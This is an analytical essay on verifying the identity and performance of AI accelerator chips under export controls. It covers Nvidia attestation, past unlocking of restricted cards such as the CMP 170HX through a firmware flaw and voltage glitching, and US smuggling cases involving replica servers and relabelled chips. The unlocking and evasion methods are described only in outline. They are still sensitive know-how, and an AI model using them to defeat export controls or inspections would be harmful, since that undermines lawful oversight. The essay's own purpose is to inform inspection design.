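Inspectors can also link a chip's identity to its performance by running a timed benchmark inside its encrypted session. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* notes that the accelerator releases the session's keys only after attestation succeeds. The chip that signed the report should therefore also be the one running the benchmark. A power meter on the card would show whether its power use rises at the same time. To cheat, an operator would then need a remote device that could both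 sign and compute, while the card on the table imitated that device's power use.

The inspector still has to match the signed identity, which describes the chip, with the serial number on the label, which describes the board. This requires a record that links the two. Nvidia is the obvious source, but the inspectorate could also create its own record on a first visit, as it could with electrical signatures. After establishing the model by other means, it would write down the serial number and the public identity key together.

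Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, try to attest a chip without the maker's key. Their program is meant for customers who rent an accelerator that offers no attestation. It measures how long different parts of the chip take to reach different parts of the memory, which reveals the layout. The older V100 behaved as one block, the H200's cache had two halves, and the B200 showed two dies with 74 working compute units each. Reaching from one B200 die to the other took an extra 30 clock cycles, or 15.5 nanoseconds. The program also times signals to known points on the internet to estimate where the chip is, and saves the results in a small file that anyone can check without a GPU.

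This distinguishes chip generations, and an inspector could use it even on a chip whose owner had slowed it down, because a lower clock speed does not change the number of dies. The H100 and the H20 are harder to tell apart because their caches should have the same two halves. Counting the working units might distinguish them. But Alpay and Alpay report these layouts for three chips with different designs, so their results do not show whether the method could distinguish two products made from the same die.

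### Why a rival state might reject the certificate

Attestation depends on Nvidia, which sets the identity keys, signs the certificates, publishes the expected measurements and decides which certificates to revoke. For its networking products, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the company both vouches for the devices and supplies the values for checking them. It adds that other organisations can build their own verifiers from those values. Such a verifier, even one built in China, would still depend on Nvidia's keys and values.

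Using a second company's service does not remove the problem. Intel describes a system with two independent verifiers, its own and Nvidia's, but Nvidia's verifier checks the accelerator, using Nvidia's stored values.

A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would have good reason to distrust Nvidia's certificates. Nvidia is subject to US law, and the US government could order it to certify an H100 as a weaker model or to keep a batch of chips out of its records. The signatures would all still be valid. Nvidia could also revoke the certificates of honest Chinese operators, which would make their chips look suspicious. American inspectors would have similar concerns if they had to accept Huawei's certificates for its Ascend accelerators. These concerns are reasonable even without evidence that either company has ever issued a false certificate, because each side has to plan for what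 the other could do during a crisis.

Wasil and colleagues classify verification methods that depend on special hardware as requiring an agreement that includes the major chip makers, and note that it is still unknown how well some of these methods work in practice. Under such an agreement, inspectors from both sides could watch Nvidia set the attestation keys, and could keep their own copies of the list linking each public key to a model. Nvidia could not then change an entry without the other side noticing. The inspectors could also save the expected measurements for each firmware version and compare them with later copies.

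These records would protect against later changes but not against a false entry on the first day. Testing a few randomly chosen new chips, as Scher and Thiergart propose, could catch such an entry. To detect an H100 recorded as an H20, inspectors could benchmark the chip in their own server before any operator had a chance to slow it down.

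## Performance locks and what happened to them

Nvidia makes several of its weaker models by restricting a strong die. A chip that is slow when inspected may therefore contain hardware that could run much faster. Whether the owner can use that hardware depends on how Nvidia enforces the restriction. Most of the public evidence comes from two cases. In 2021, Nvidia limited cryptocurrency mining on gaming cards. In 2026, owners of a mining card with the A100's die recovered most of its speed and memory.

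### The limit on cryptocurrency mining

Until September 2022, owners of graphics cards could earn Ethereum's cryptocurrency by mining, which meant having the cards guess at a mathematical puzzle. The number of guesses per second, usually given in millions (MH/s), is called the hash rate. Miners were competing with gamers for cards, so Nvidia wanted to make its new RTX 3060 less attractive to miners. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, announced on Nvidia's blog on 18 February that the card's driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about half. Games would still run at full speed because the driver looked only for mining.

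*Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes an Nvidia statement that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limit. According to XDA Developers' *Ethereum mining restrictions on NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 unlocked*, Nvidia also said that going back to an older driver would not restore the card's mining speed.

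The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and the limit failed less than three weeks later because of a mistake by Nvidia. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that a new driver for developers lacked the full code for slowing the card, and that two German news sites confirmed it mined at full speed. bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021) dates the first solid reports to 15 March. Nvidia spokesman Bryan Del Rizzo admitted in TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?* that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limit in some configurations.

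Notebookcheck reported 45 to 50 MH/s with the driver, compared with 25 under the limit, and noted that the driver was still easy to download after Nvidia had withdrawn it. Nvidia did not explain in its statement how the handshake worked, but a check that accepts genuine Nvidia drivers would have accepted this one too, so a signature protects a limit only if the company never signs a version without it.

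Later in 2021 Nvidia extended the limit to new versions of the RTX 3060 Ti, 3070 and 3080, but this time outsiders partly got around it. In August, TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) reported that a mining program had raised limited cards from 50 percent of their full hash rate to between 68 and 70 percent.

Most models did not regain full Ethereum mining speed until May 2022. The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* (2022) reported that NiceHash, a mining software company, had announced a program on 7 May that restored it. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* described an outside test in which an RTX 3080 Ti reached 117 MH/s, compared with 85–88 MH/s before. Some owners of other cards saw no improvement. KitGuru noted that the program restored only Ethereum mining and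 that Nvidia's blocks on other algorithms remained.

The RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080 had a newer version of the limit, which lasted only days longer. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022) reported on 19 May that NiceHash had recovered 90 percent of the cards' full speed, and Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* gives the same figure.

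In October 2022 Nvidia dropped the limit altogether. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that an ordinary driver update had removed it without any mention in the release notes. One owner measured 112 MH/s on an RTX 3080 Ti. eTeknix pointed out that the limit served little purpose by then, because Ethereum had already switched to a system that does not need mining.

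This history only partly applies to export-compliant chips. NiceHash did not explain its method, so it is unclear whether anyone outside Nvidia ever broke the handshake. Programmers may instead have made mining harder for the driver to recognise. A limit that slows all matrix arithmetic, like the H20's, would not have that weakness, because it does not depend on recognising a task.

### A mining card with the A100's die

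Nvidia introduced CMP, a line of cards for professional miners, on the same day as the mining limit. The fastest, the CMP 170HX, followed later in 2021. It uses the A100's die, the GA100, with 70 compute units enabled instead of 108, and has 8 or 10 GB of usable memory. Ethereum mining depends mainly on memory bandwidth, so Nvidia did not restrict bandwidth but did restrict the kinds of arithmetic that miners did not need.

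Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, tested whether an 8 GB card could still be useful for AI. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the card reached 0.39 TFLOPS, about 1/32 of the theoretical speed of its 70 units. The restriction applied to one type of instruction, which multiplies and adds in a single step. Programs that avoided these instructions reached 6.2 TFLOPS, half the theoretical speed. Xing found no such improvement for 64-bit arithmetic and wrote that there was "no known method" of recovering the lost speed.

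Xing also ran a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters on the card. It processed prompts at 14 to 45 percent of the speed Xing had predicted by scaling down an A100's results, probably because the program could not use the tensor cores. Text generation, which depends more on memory bandwidth, reached 39 to 78 percent of the predicted speed.

In 2025, four years after the card's release, its lock therefore looked fairly successful. But in June 2026, Jon Pry, a researcher at Arizona State University, published a paper on a flaw in the software of the chip's security processor. KOCPC's *Best-value modded AI card appears!* (2026), an article on a Taiwanese technology site, reports that Pry used the flaw to lift most of the restrictions without altering the hardware. In August, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* reported that software had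 raised the usable memory of 8 GB cards to as much as 64 GB, and that of 10 GB cards to 40 GB, by unlocking memory already in the package.

A thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, contains July 2026 measurements of eight such cards. The table compares these measurements with Xing's results. The expected arithmetic speeds are the A100's ratings scaled down to 70 units.

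| Function | Expected from 70 units | As sold (Xing) | With Xing's workaround | After the 2026 software change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 202 | 6.3 | – | 163 |
| 32-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 12.6 | 0.39 | 6.2 | 12.6 |
| 64-bit arithmetic (TFLOPS) | 12.6 with tensor cores | 0.2 | no gain | 11.6 |
| 8-bit integer matrix arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | 404 | – | – | 44 |
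| Usable memory (GB) | – | 8 | 8 | 64 |

An anonymous forum post is weak evidence by itself, but its figures are plausible. The 16-bit result is 80 percent of the expected peak, which is normal for a large matrix multiplication. *FACEB13D exploit* (Krohn, 2026), a talk at a German hacker conference that September, also gives the recovered peak as 200 TFLOPS. The eight cards differed by less than 2.5 percent. Only 8-bit integer arithmetic remained heavily restricted, at about a ninth of the expected speed.

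In November 2026 a hardware researcher went further by changing the fuses. Kate (2026) reports in *Using voltage glitching to unleash the A100 in my mining card* that she enabled 120 to 126 of the 128 compute units on the die, depending on the card. She also recovered the full 80 GB of memory, the NVLink connection between cards and a faster PCIe connection to the server. A fuse cannot be unset, but Kate found a way to set more fuses on a finished card, which undid the effect of the factory's settings. Ernicke notes in *Nvidia-Mining-GPU* that the change is permanent, requires soldering and can ruin the card.

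Kate puts the modified cards at about 1.2 times the speed of an A100. Amir (2026), in *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*, cautions that this rests on a single benchmark. The extra units would account for a gain of 11 to 17 percent at the same clock speed, so Kate's figure is believable but perhaps slightly high. The memory result has more support. Nine of Kate's ten cards had 80 GB of working memory and the tenth had 64 GB. Popular AI (2026), in *NVIDIA CMP 170HX*, reports that other owners have reproduced the modification. Because Kate's sample was only ten cards, the true share with 80 GB could be as low as 61 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

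The change is large enough to move the card across the US export thresholds. As sold, the CMP 170HX does about 50 TFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic without its tensor cores, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of about 800, below every threshold in the 2023 rule. With 120 to 126 units and working tensor cores, its TPP would be roughly 5,500 to 5,800, above both the top of the rule's lower tier (4,800) and an A100 (about 5,000). The number of cards is modest, however. Xing estimated from Nvidia's mining revenue that the company had sold 12,000 to 37,000, though this depends on guesses about how the revenue divided among models.

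Kate's modified cards still report the mining card's device number, 20C2. An inspector could therefore detect one sold as an A100 by reading the number, unless the seller had falsified it too. The same check would fail if an operator declared the card as a CMP 170HX, the model Nvidia sold it as. The number would match the declaration, but the card would be at least as powerful as an A100. Reading the memory size would reveal the modification if the inspector used trusted software.

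### Five ways to enforce a limit

The table orders restrictions roughly from the easiest to reverse to the hardest.

| Where the limit is | Example | Reported reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | part of the RTX 3060's mining limit | Nvidia's own driver in March 2021 |
| Signed firmware | arithmetic and memory limits on the CMP 170HX | most of them, through software, in 2026 |
| Board components | parts missing from the CMP 170HX's PCIe connection | owners have added the parts |
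| Fused-off units | 58 of the 128 compute units on the CMP 170HX | 50 to 56 of them, in November 2026 |
| Absent circuits | 8-bit floating-point arithmetic on the A100 | impossible without a new die |

A driver limit is the weakest kind of performance lock because a server's owner normally chooses which driver to install. Nvidia tried to strengthen its mining limit by tying the driver to the chip and its firmware, but one of Nvidia's own driver releases still removed the limit. An inspector can most easily find a driver limit by testing the card with a different driver in a trusted server. If the speed changes, at least part of the limit is in the driver.

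Signed firmware is harder to change because the chip accepts only code with Nvidia's signature. But the CMP 170HX's firmware limits failed because of a flaw in Nvidia's signed code, without anyone stealing the signing key.

The missing board components are a less serious obstacle. KOCPC reports that Nvidia left out parts for 12 of the card's 16 PCIe lanes, and users on the forum describe buying cards with those parts added. Adding them takes soldering skill but no knowledge of Nvidia's security. An inspector can see the added parts by comparing the board with a photograph of an unmodified one.

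According to KOCPC, many of the CMP 170HX's restrictions are stored in fuses, which firmware reads to apply the restrictions. Pry's software could therefore override some restrictions without changing the fuses. An inspector who learns that a manufacturer "fused off" a feature still has to find out whether the fuse physically disconnects the circuit or only stores a setting that firmware applies.

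Some fused-off units have real defects, which limits what an owner can gain by enabling them. Kate's cards had between two and eight units that she did not enable, and one card lacked a fifth of the memory. Ernicke points out that Kate's results cannot show how many of Nvidia's restrictions were due to faults and how many were meant to separate products. But the A100's 108 units are clearly a cautious choice, since dies that Nvidia had sold as mining cards had more working units than that.

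The only firm limit on what a chip can do is the circuits it lacks. No modification can give a GA100 a 129th compute unit or the 8-bit floating-point circuits of newer designs. Software can emulate a missing function on other circuits, but usually much more slowly. Photographs of the die show which circuits exist, and therefore the most an owner could recover.

The order does not predict how long a limit will last. Outsiders needed about fifteen months to defeat the mining limit on most cards, while the CMP 170HX's restrictions lasted nearly five years. But miners had an immediate reason to attack the mining limit, and few people wanted an old mining card until AI made memory valuable. Forum users recall the CMP 170HX selling for $150 to $200 before the software became public and about $1,300 afterwards. The incentive to restore an H20 is much greater, because each one costs around $12,000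 and a company may own thousands.

### Chips made for the Chinese market

Of the export-compliant models, the A800 has the most in common with the CMP 170HX. Both use the GA100 die, and Kate says the flaw is in that die. The A800's main restriction is a slower NVLink, and her modified mining cards regained NVLink. If Nvidia enforces the A800's limit in a similar way, someone could probably turn an A800 into a full A100. She did not test an A800, so this is an inference.

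The H800 also has slower links, but its GH100 die is newer and may not have the GA100's flaws. According to KOCPC, Pry's paper argues that the security of the H100 and Blackwell chips also depends heavily on privileged firmware. That is a reason to test them, but it doesn't show that they have the same weakness.

The H20 seems to have some compute units disabled, probably fused off, and its tensor cores slowed. The slowdown resembles the CMP 170HX's limits on particular kinds of arithmetic, which people removed with software. Removing only the slowdown would bring an H20 to about 585 TFLOPS, for a TPP of about 9,400, which is four times its declared value and well above the 4,800 threshold. Enabling more units would raise the TPP further.

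The reduced GeForce cards seem to be limited in different ways. The RTX 4090 D has fewer enabled compute units than the RTX 4090, so its limit is probably in the fuses. The RTX 5090 D has as many units as the RTX 5090 but a lower AI speed, which suggests a limit on the rate of certain operations. heise online and Gamers Nexus reported on cards with extra memory from China. These cards show that workshops can alter a card and make it run, but extra memory does not restore missing compute units.

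The published recoveries described above all concern the CMP 170HX. They do not show that anyone has restored an A800, H800, H20 or reduced GeForce card, or that doing so is impossible. Hobbyists with cheap mining cards are eager to publish their results, but a company that had restored a thousand H20s would have strong reasons to keep it secret, since publicity could lead the United States to stop further sales and Nvidia to fix the flaw.

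The CMP 170HX also shows how quickly a claim that no unlocking method exists can become outdated when the locked circuits are still on the die. Xing's remark about 64-bit arithmetic was true in May 2025, but forum users measured nearly full speed fourteen months later. Pry could not enable the faster PCIe connection in June 2026 and, as KOCPC reports, described the remaining limits as "no method found" rather than "proven unbreakable". Kate enabled the faster connection five months later.

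### How an inspector should treat a limited chip

A restriction often leaves an odd pattern in a chip's speeds. On an unrestricted GA100, ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is four times as fast as 32-bit arithmetic. On the CMP 170HX as sold, it is about 130 times as fast. No defect would slow one type of instruction on every unit by the same amount, so an inspector who found this ratio could be confident that the manufacturer had imposed a limit. The inspector could not tell from the ratio whether the limit was in firmware or in the circuits.

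For that, inspectors would need Nvidia's design documents, or a laboratory to try removing the limits from sample chips. Removing a limit would prove that it is reversible, but a failed attempt would show only that one team could not do it in the time available. Under an agreement between governments, the laboratory could try again whenever researchers published a new flaw, and the inspectorate could keep the details secret.

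One inspection is not enough to confirm that a chip limited by software has stayed limited. Popular AI describes the software change that gives a CMP 170HX 64 GB of memory as reversible, so an operator could use the extra memory for months and restore the limit before inspectors arrived. The inspectors would find a card with the correct die, device number, memory size and speed. Kate's fuse changes are permanent, so an inspector has a better chance of finding them, although the operator could still use software to hide the extra speed.

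Results can also become outdated without any cheating, as when Nvidia removed the mining limit in an ordinary driver update and did not list the change. Inspectors should therefore record the driver and firmware versions with each speed measurement, and retest the chip model whenever either changes. Attestation could help confirm the versions on chips that support it, as long as the signed firmware has no flaw like the GA100's.

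An agreement could avoid some of this work by counting each chip according to what its hardware could do. At their declared speed, 100 H20s would fall just under the 16-H100 limit that Scher and colleagues propose. If their tensor cores ran at the full rate, the same chips would equal 59 H100s with no extra compute units. Counting them as 59 would be safer if Nvidia restricts the tensor cores in firmware, but it would penalise honest owners if the restriction is physically irreversible. A benchmark of the H20 cannot show which kind of restriction Nvidia uses.

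## Inspections of real shipments and warehouses

The best-documented inspections of AI accelerators come from US smuggling cases, where the alleged deceptions were much cruder than unlocking a limited chip. Prosecutors allege that one group showed inspectors non-working servers and that another shipped real Nvidia chips under an invented brand name. Since January 2026, the United States has required a laboratory to test the performance of some chips before companies export them to China. This test comes closer to checking the declared model than any known inspection in the smuggling cases.

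### The Super Micro warehouse

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the Californian server maker Super Micro Computer (Supermicro). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in the Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use, and that a shipping firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China without a licence. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

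As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, defendants Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that suggested the buyer had enough data-centre space for all the servers.

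EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that the compliance team recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025. Prosecutors allege that the team was shown non-working replicas because the real servers had already gone to China. The local news site KION reports that one auditor was allegedly away at entertainment paid for by the buyer, and received photos and videos of the replicas from Sun instead.

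The Commerce Department, which enforces export controls, arranged its own inspection for December 2025. Prosecutors allege that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it. Surveillance cameras recorded the two using a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers on the boxes and replicas. EconoTimes dates the recording to 18 December, the day before the inspection. During the visit, Sun allegedly posed as an assistant at a law firm representing the buyer and made false statements to the Commerce officer.

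Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters report, dates the plea to 8 October 2026. EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to 12 November, but the Reuters report appeared a month earlier, so October must be right for the plea itself. Sun must give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask, and a judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027.

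Constantin (2026) writes in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that Sun admitted helping to divert the servers, but attributes the details about the replicas and the hair dryer to the indictment. Those details are therefore still best treated as allegations, although the Department of Justice has published stills from the recording. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court on 3 May 2027. Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant, and its chief executive describes it as a victim in *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026).

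Liang also writes that the scheme deceived both the company's compliance team and federal authorities. If so, the replicas passed both the company's and the government's inspections. The Department of Justice, however, describes the December preparations only as an attempt to pass inspection.

### Opening a server and switching it on

According to prosecutors, none of the replica servers worked, so switching one on would have exposed it. Opening one might also have been enough, because a typical AI server holds eight accelerators under large heat sinks, and an inspector who had seen a photograph of the inside would notice if they were missing. But a forger could fill the case with scrap boards, much as the makers of fake RTX 4090s used dummy memory chips, so switching the server on is the better test.

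A warehouse may not have enough power for a full test, since eight H100s alone can draw 5.6 kilowatts. The inspector could still plug a server into an ordinary socket and check whether its baseboard management controller starts up and gives a serial number. A replica would not respond. If the owner blamed a fault, the inspector could try several more servers. It would be hard to explain why none of the new servers in a warehouse started.

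If all 2,107 servers were replicas, testing one would have been enough to detect a replica. If half were, testing four at random would have had a 94 percent chance of detecting at least one. The inspector has to choose which servers to test, because an owner could set aside a few genuine ones for demonstrations.

Checking serial numbers would have been much less useful, because the stickers on the replicas could have matched the list. A search for tampered labels might also have failed, because a label removed with a hair dryer may show little damage. Repeating the inspection did not help much either, because the company's audit and the government's visit covered some of the same replicas, and anyone who relied on appearance and labels would have mistaken them for real both times.

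Records from outside the warehouse, such as electricity bills, could also have raised doubts. If each of the 2,107 servers had held eight H100s, the accelerators alone would have needed up to 11.8 megawatts when running, so a company using them would have had large bills. Keeping the servers in storage would explain the lack of such bills, but an inspector could then ask why the company had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on servers it left in boxes.

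A better-funded group could have replaced the servers with working ones that contained cheaper accelerators. These would pass a power-on test, so the inspector would also have to read the accelerators' identifiers or run a benchmark. But even a power-on test would make the deception far more expensive, because smugglers could no longer use empty cases. Filling 2,107 servers with A100s, at eight per server and $10,000 each, would cost about $170 million.

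### Nvidia boards relabelled as SANDKYAN

In a separate case in Houston, real Nvidia chips were allegedly given false labels. *Criminal Complaint* (Fox, 2025), a sworn statement by a Commerce Department agent, describes a network that obtained A100s, H100s and H200s through front buyers. Workers at US warehouses allegedly replaced Nvidia's labels with ones that said SANDKYAN, which investigators believe is a fake company. The export papers described the goods as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers".

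Investigators discovered the relabeling of Nvidia processors in a New Jersey warehouse by seeing it happen, not by testing chips. They received information about pallets of the processors on 10 May 2025. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, went to the warehouse and saw people changing the labels. The government then detained the shipment.

The intended recipient believed that the undercover agent had stolen the chips. One of the alleged conspirators offered $1 million for their release, but wanted someone to inspect them first. Benlin Yuan, the president of an IT company in Virginia, allegedly helped arrange six inspectors, at least four of whom worked for the company. He also allegedly agreed to make sure that the inspectors did not say the goods were going to China. The network was ready to deceive customs officers about the chips, but like any buyer, it had reason to check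 that they were real.

For a different batch, a member of the network told an employee of Yuan's company to replace Nvidia's labels with fake ones. Yuan allegedly objected that the fake ones would look suspicious, so the employee removed the originals without replacing them. A missing label is therefore also a warning sign.

Only some of these allegations have led to guilty pleas. Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reports that Alan Hao Hsu of Houston and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, and that investigators seized more than $50 million worth of processors. The relabelling is alleged in the charges against Yuan and Fanyue "Tom" Gong. The Department of Justice's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* says Gong's workers changed the labels at his direction. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) accuses Gong of conspiracy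 and smuggling. The accounts of what Yuan and Gong did come from sworn complaints, which set out grounds for a charge but do not establish guilt.

Declaring an H100 as an adapter is an extreme form of downward substitution, because the declared part has no computing power. It is also easy to detect once someone examines the part. Removing the heat sink would reveal the die and its memory stacks, and the device number would identify the model. The smuggling network did not have to slow the chip down, because it was relying on customs officers not to test the part.

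Deciding which boxes to open is difficult, because a pallet labeled as adapters gives inspectors no obvious reason to run a matrix benchmark on its contents. A customs officer could look up the brand and, if investigators are right about SANDKYAN, would find no such manufacturer. The officer could also check whether the price and weight fit the declared goods, since $25,000 would be an unusual price for an adapter. Bank records can lead investigators to a shipment even when its labels are false. The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that a company called Fortune Global sent $1.5 million to Hao Global on 15 January 2025. Two days later, Hsu paid the same amount to Lenovo as a deposit on an order worth $55.6 million.

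### Other investigations

EconoTimes' survey covers five US prosecutions with 14 defendants. In a Tampa case, the supposed buyer was a real-estate company that had never completed a deal. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork named Malaysia or Singapore as the destination, and exports there did not require a licence at the time. None of the frauds in the survey involved declaring one accelerator as another, though this may only mean that nobody has caught such a fraud. But smugglers who can hide the destination, or declare the goods as adapters, have little need to make an H100 look like an H20. If customs officers became better at recognising accelerators, smugglers would have more reason to try such a disguise.

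Prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought a related case on 24 August 2026. EconoTimes reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight. EconoTimes also reports an allegation that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 reached China. The defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office and two sales managers at Super Micro's Taiwan branch. If the charges are true, people inside the supply chain helped to mislead the authorities. Insiders might also be able to mislead inspections that identify chips from a manufacturer's or distributor's records, by altering those records or supplying a false customer name.

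Malaysia and Singapore stepped up their investigations in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, Malaysia is examining whether AI hardware imported by a Megaspeed subsidiary later left the country. Singapore has charged another executive over purchases of 917 servers that may contain Nvidia accelerators. A company linked to the controversy has also announced an inventory audit to account for all its restricted processors. An audit that only counted boxes and read stickers would be of little use, as the count of 2,107 servers illustrates.

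On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require licences, unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States. This lets the department ask about more shipments before they leave, but it does not help an inspector in a foreign warehouse recognise a replica.

### The laboratory test for H200 exports

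The US rule of 15 January 2026 deals with declared exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues export licences, previously presumed it would refuse licences to send chips as powerful as the H200 to China or Macau. It now reviews applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, at about 15,830 and 4,800 GB/s, but the B200 exceeds both limits, at 36,000 and 8,000 GB/s. The change applies only to exports from the United States, so a chip packaged in Asia would have to pass through the United States first to qualify.

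The exporter must declare five figures: TPP, total memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, the capacity of the memory inside the package, and peak power use at maximum TPP. It must also explain any changes to the specifications since the model's launch. An independent laboratory then reviews every shipment before it leaves the country. The laboratory can test a representative sample instead of every chip, but it must choose the sample itself. It must confirm that the first four figures are "at or below" the declared values, and the exporter must send the laboratory's certificate to BIS before shipping.

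The definitions affect what the laboratory has to measure. Memory bandwidth includes both the memory stacks in the package and any separate memory chips on the board. Interconnect bandwidth covers all of the chip's inputs and outputs in both directions, except links to other chips in the same package. For an H200, the total includes about 128 GB/s from PCIe as well as 900 GB/s from NVLink, so the laboratory has to test both.

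The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and carry out the tests there. No company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. It cannot have a financial stake in anyone involved in the sale, or gain from the export except through its fee. However, the exporter chooses the laboratory, so a laboratory that often rejects shipments might lose business. BIS can counter this by disqualifying a laboratory at any time and for any reason. Exporters that use a disqualified laboratory lose access to case-by-case review until they choose another, which gives them some reason to avoid careless laboratories.

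The rule does not set a sample size, a test method or an allowance for measurement error. It does not list approved laboratories or require them to publish their results. One laboratory could run a short benchmark on three chips while another X-rayed fifty, and both could issue a certificate. If 1 percent of the chips in a large shipment exceeded the declared figures, a perfect test on a random sample of 22 would still miss all of them about 80 percent of the time.

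### Proving an upper limit

Because of the phrase "at or below", the laboratory has to establish a chip's maximum performance. A speed test alone cannot show this, because the exporter could have slowed the chip down beforehand.

A stronger chip might pass without being slowed, because the power limit keeps chips well below their rated speed. If an H200 sustains about 70 percent of its rating, as an H100 SXM does, a chip with a true peak 40 percent above the declared 989 TFLOPS would sustain less than that figure. Its TPP would be about 22,000, above the rule's limit of 21,000. A laboratory should therefore compare its results with those of genuine H200s instead of the rated speed. A reading of 900 TFLOPS would need an explanation even though it is below the declared figure.

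For the H200, the laboratory can get much better evidence by identifying the hardware. Removing the heat sink reveals one die and six memory stacks on an H200, while the B200 and B300 each have two large dies. Enabling all 144 compute units on the H200's die instead of 132, at the same clock speed, would raise its TPP to about 17,300. Reaching a TPP of 21,000 would also require increasing the clock speed by more than a fifth. All six memory stacks are already in use, so there is no spare memory to unlock.

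Identifying the die would show that an H200 is very unlikely to exceed the rule's TPP limit, but not that the chip is at or below the exporter's declared figure. An H200 with all 144 units enabled would be 9 percent faster than declared, and a photograph of the silicon could not reveal this. The laboratory would need to read the number of enabled units through software it trusts, or compare the chip's speed with that of several genuine H200s at a fixed clock.

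Memory capacity also needs a physical check. A laboratory that relied on the size the driver reported would have certified the CMP 170HX mining card at 8 or 10 GB. An X-ray of the package would have given the laboratory a reason to ask about the card's locked memory.

The rule makes reference samples easier to find than in most inspections because it covers only models already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. A laboratory can therefore buy the same model on the open market. The rule also caps each model's exports to China and Macau at half the total TPP that US customers have received. A version made only for China would have no US sales and could not qualify, which excludes the kind of specially limited chip for which an upper limit is hardest to prove.

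The quantity limit also depends on the declared model being correct. A B200 has about 2.3 times the TPP of an H200, so a B200 declared as an H200 would use less than half as much of the quota as it should.

The exporter has to declare a chip's peak power, but it is not among the four figures that the laboratory must confirm under the rule. Measuring it would still be useful, because the laboratory could then further test any chip that drew far less than its declared peak during a heavy matrix multiplication.

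### From the laboratory to the customer

A certificate describes the chips that the laboratory tested, but the rule does not require the laboratory to seal the boxes or record serial numbers. An exporter could in principle send H200s to the laboratory and then ship something else. In the Super Micro case, servers were allegedly repackaged on their way to China. BIS states that it will routinely confirm parts of the exporter's certification by any method it considers appropriate, so it could open boxes at the port and compare the chips inside with the laboratory's sample.

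That comparison would be much stronger if the laboratory recorded each chip's permanent identifier and public attestation key. An inspector in China could later use attestation to detect a swapped chip, even one with a perfect copy of the original's sticker, unless the owner relayed the request to the original chip.

These measures only affect people who apply for a licence. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case never had one, and Fox states that neither Yuan nor the companies involved had a licence or a pending application, so their chips would not have gone to a laboratory for testing. Finding such shipments depends on informants, payment records and customs officers inspecting the right boxes.
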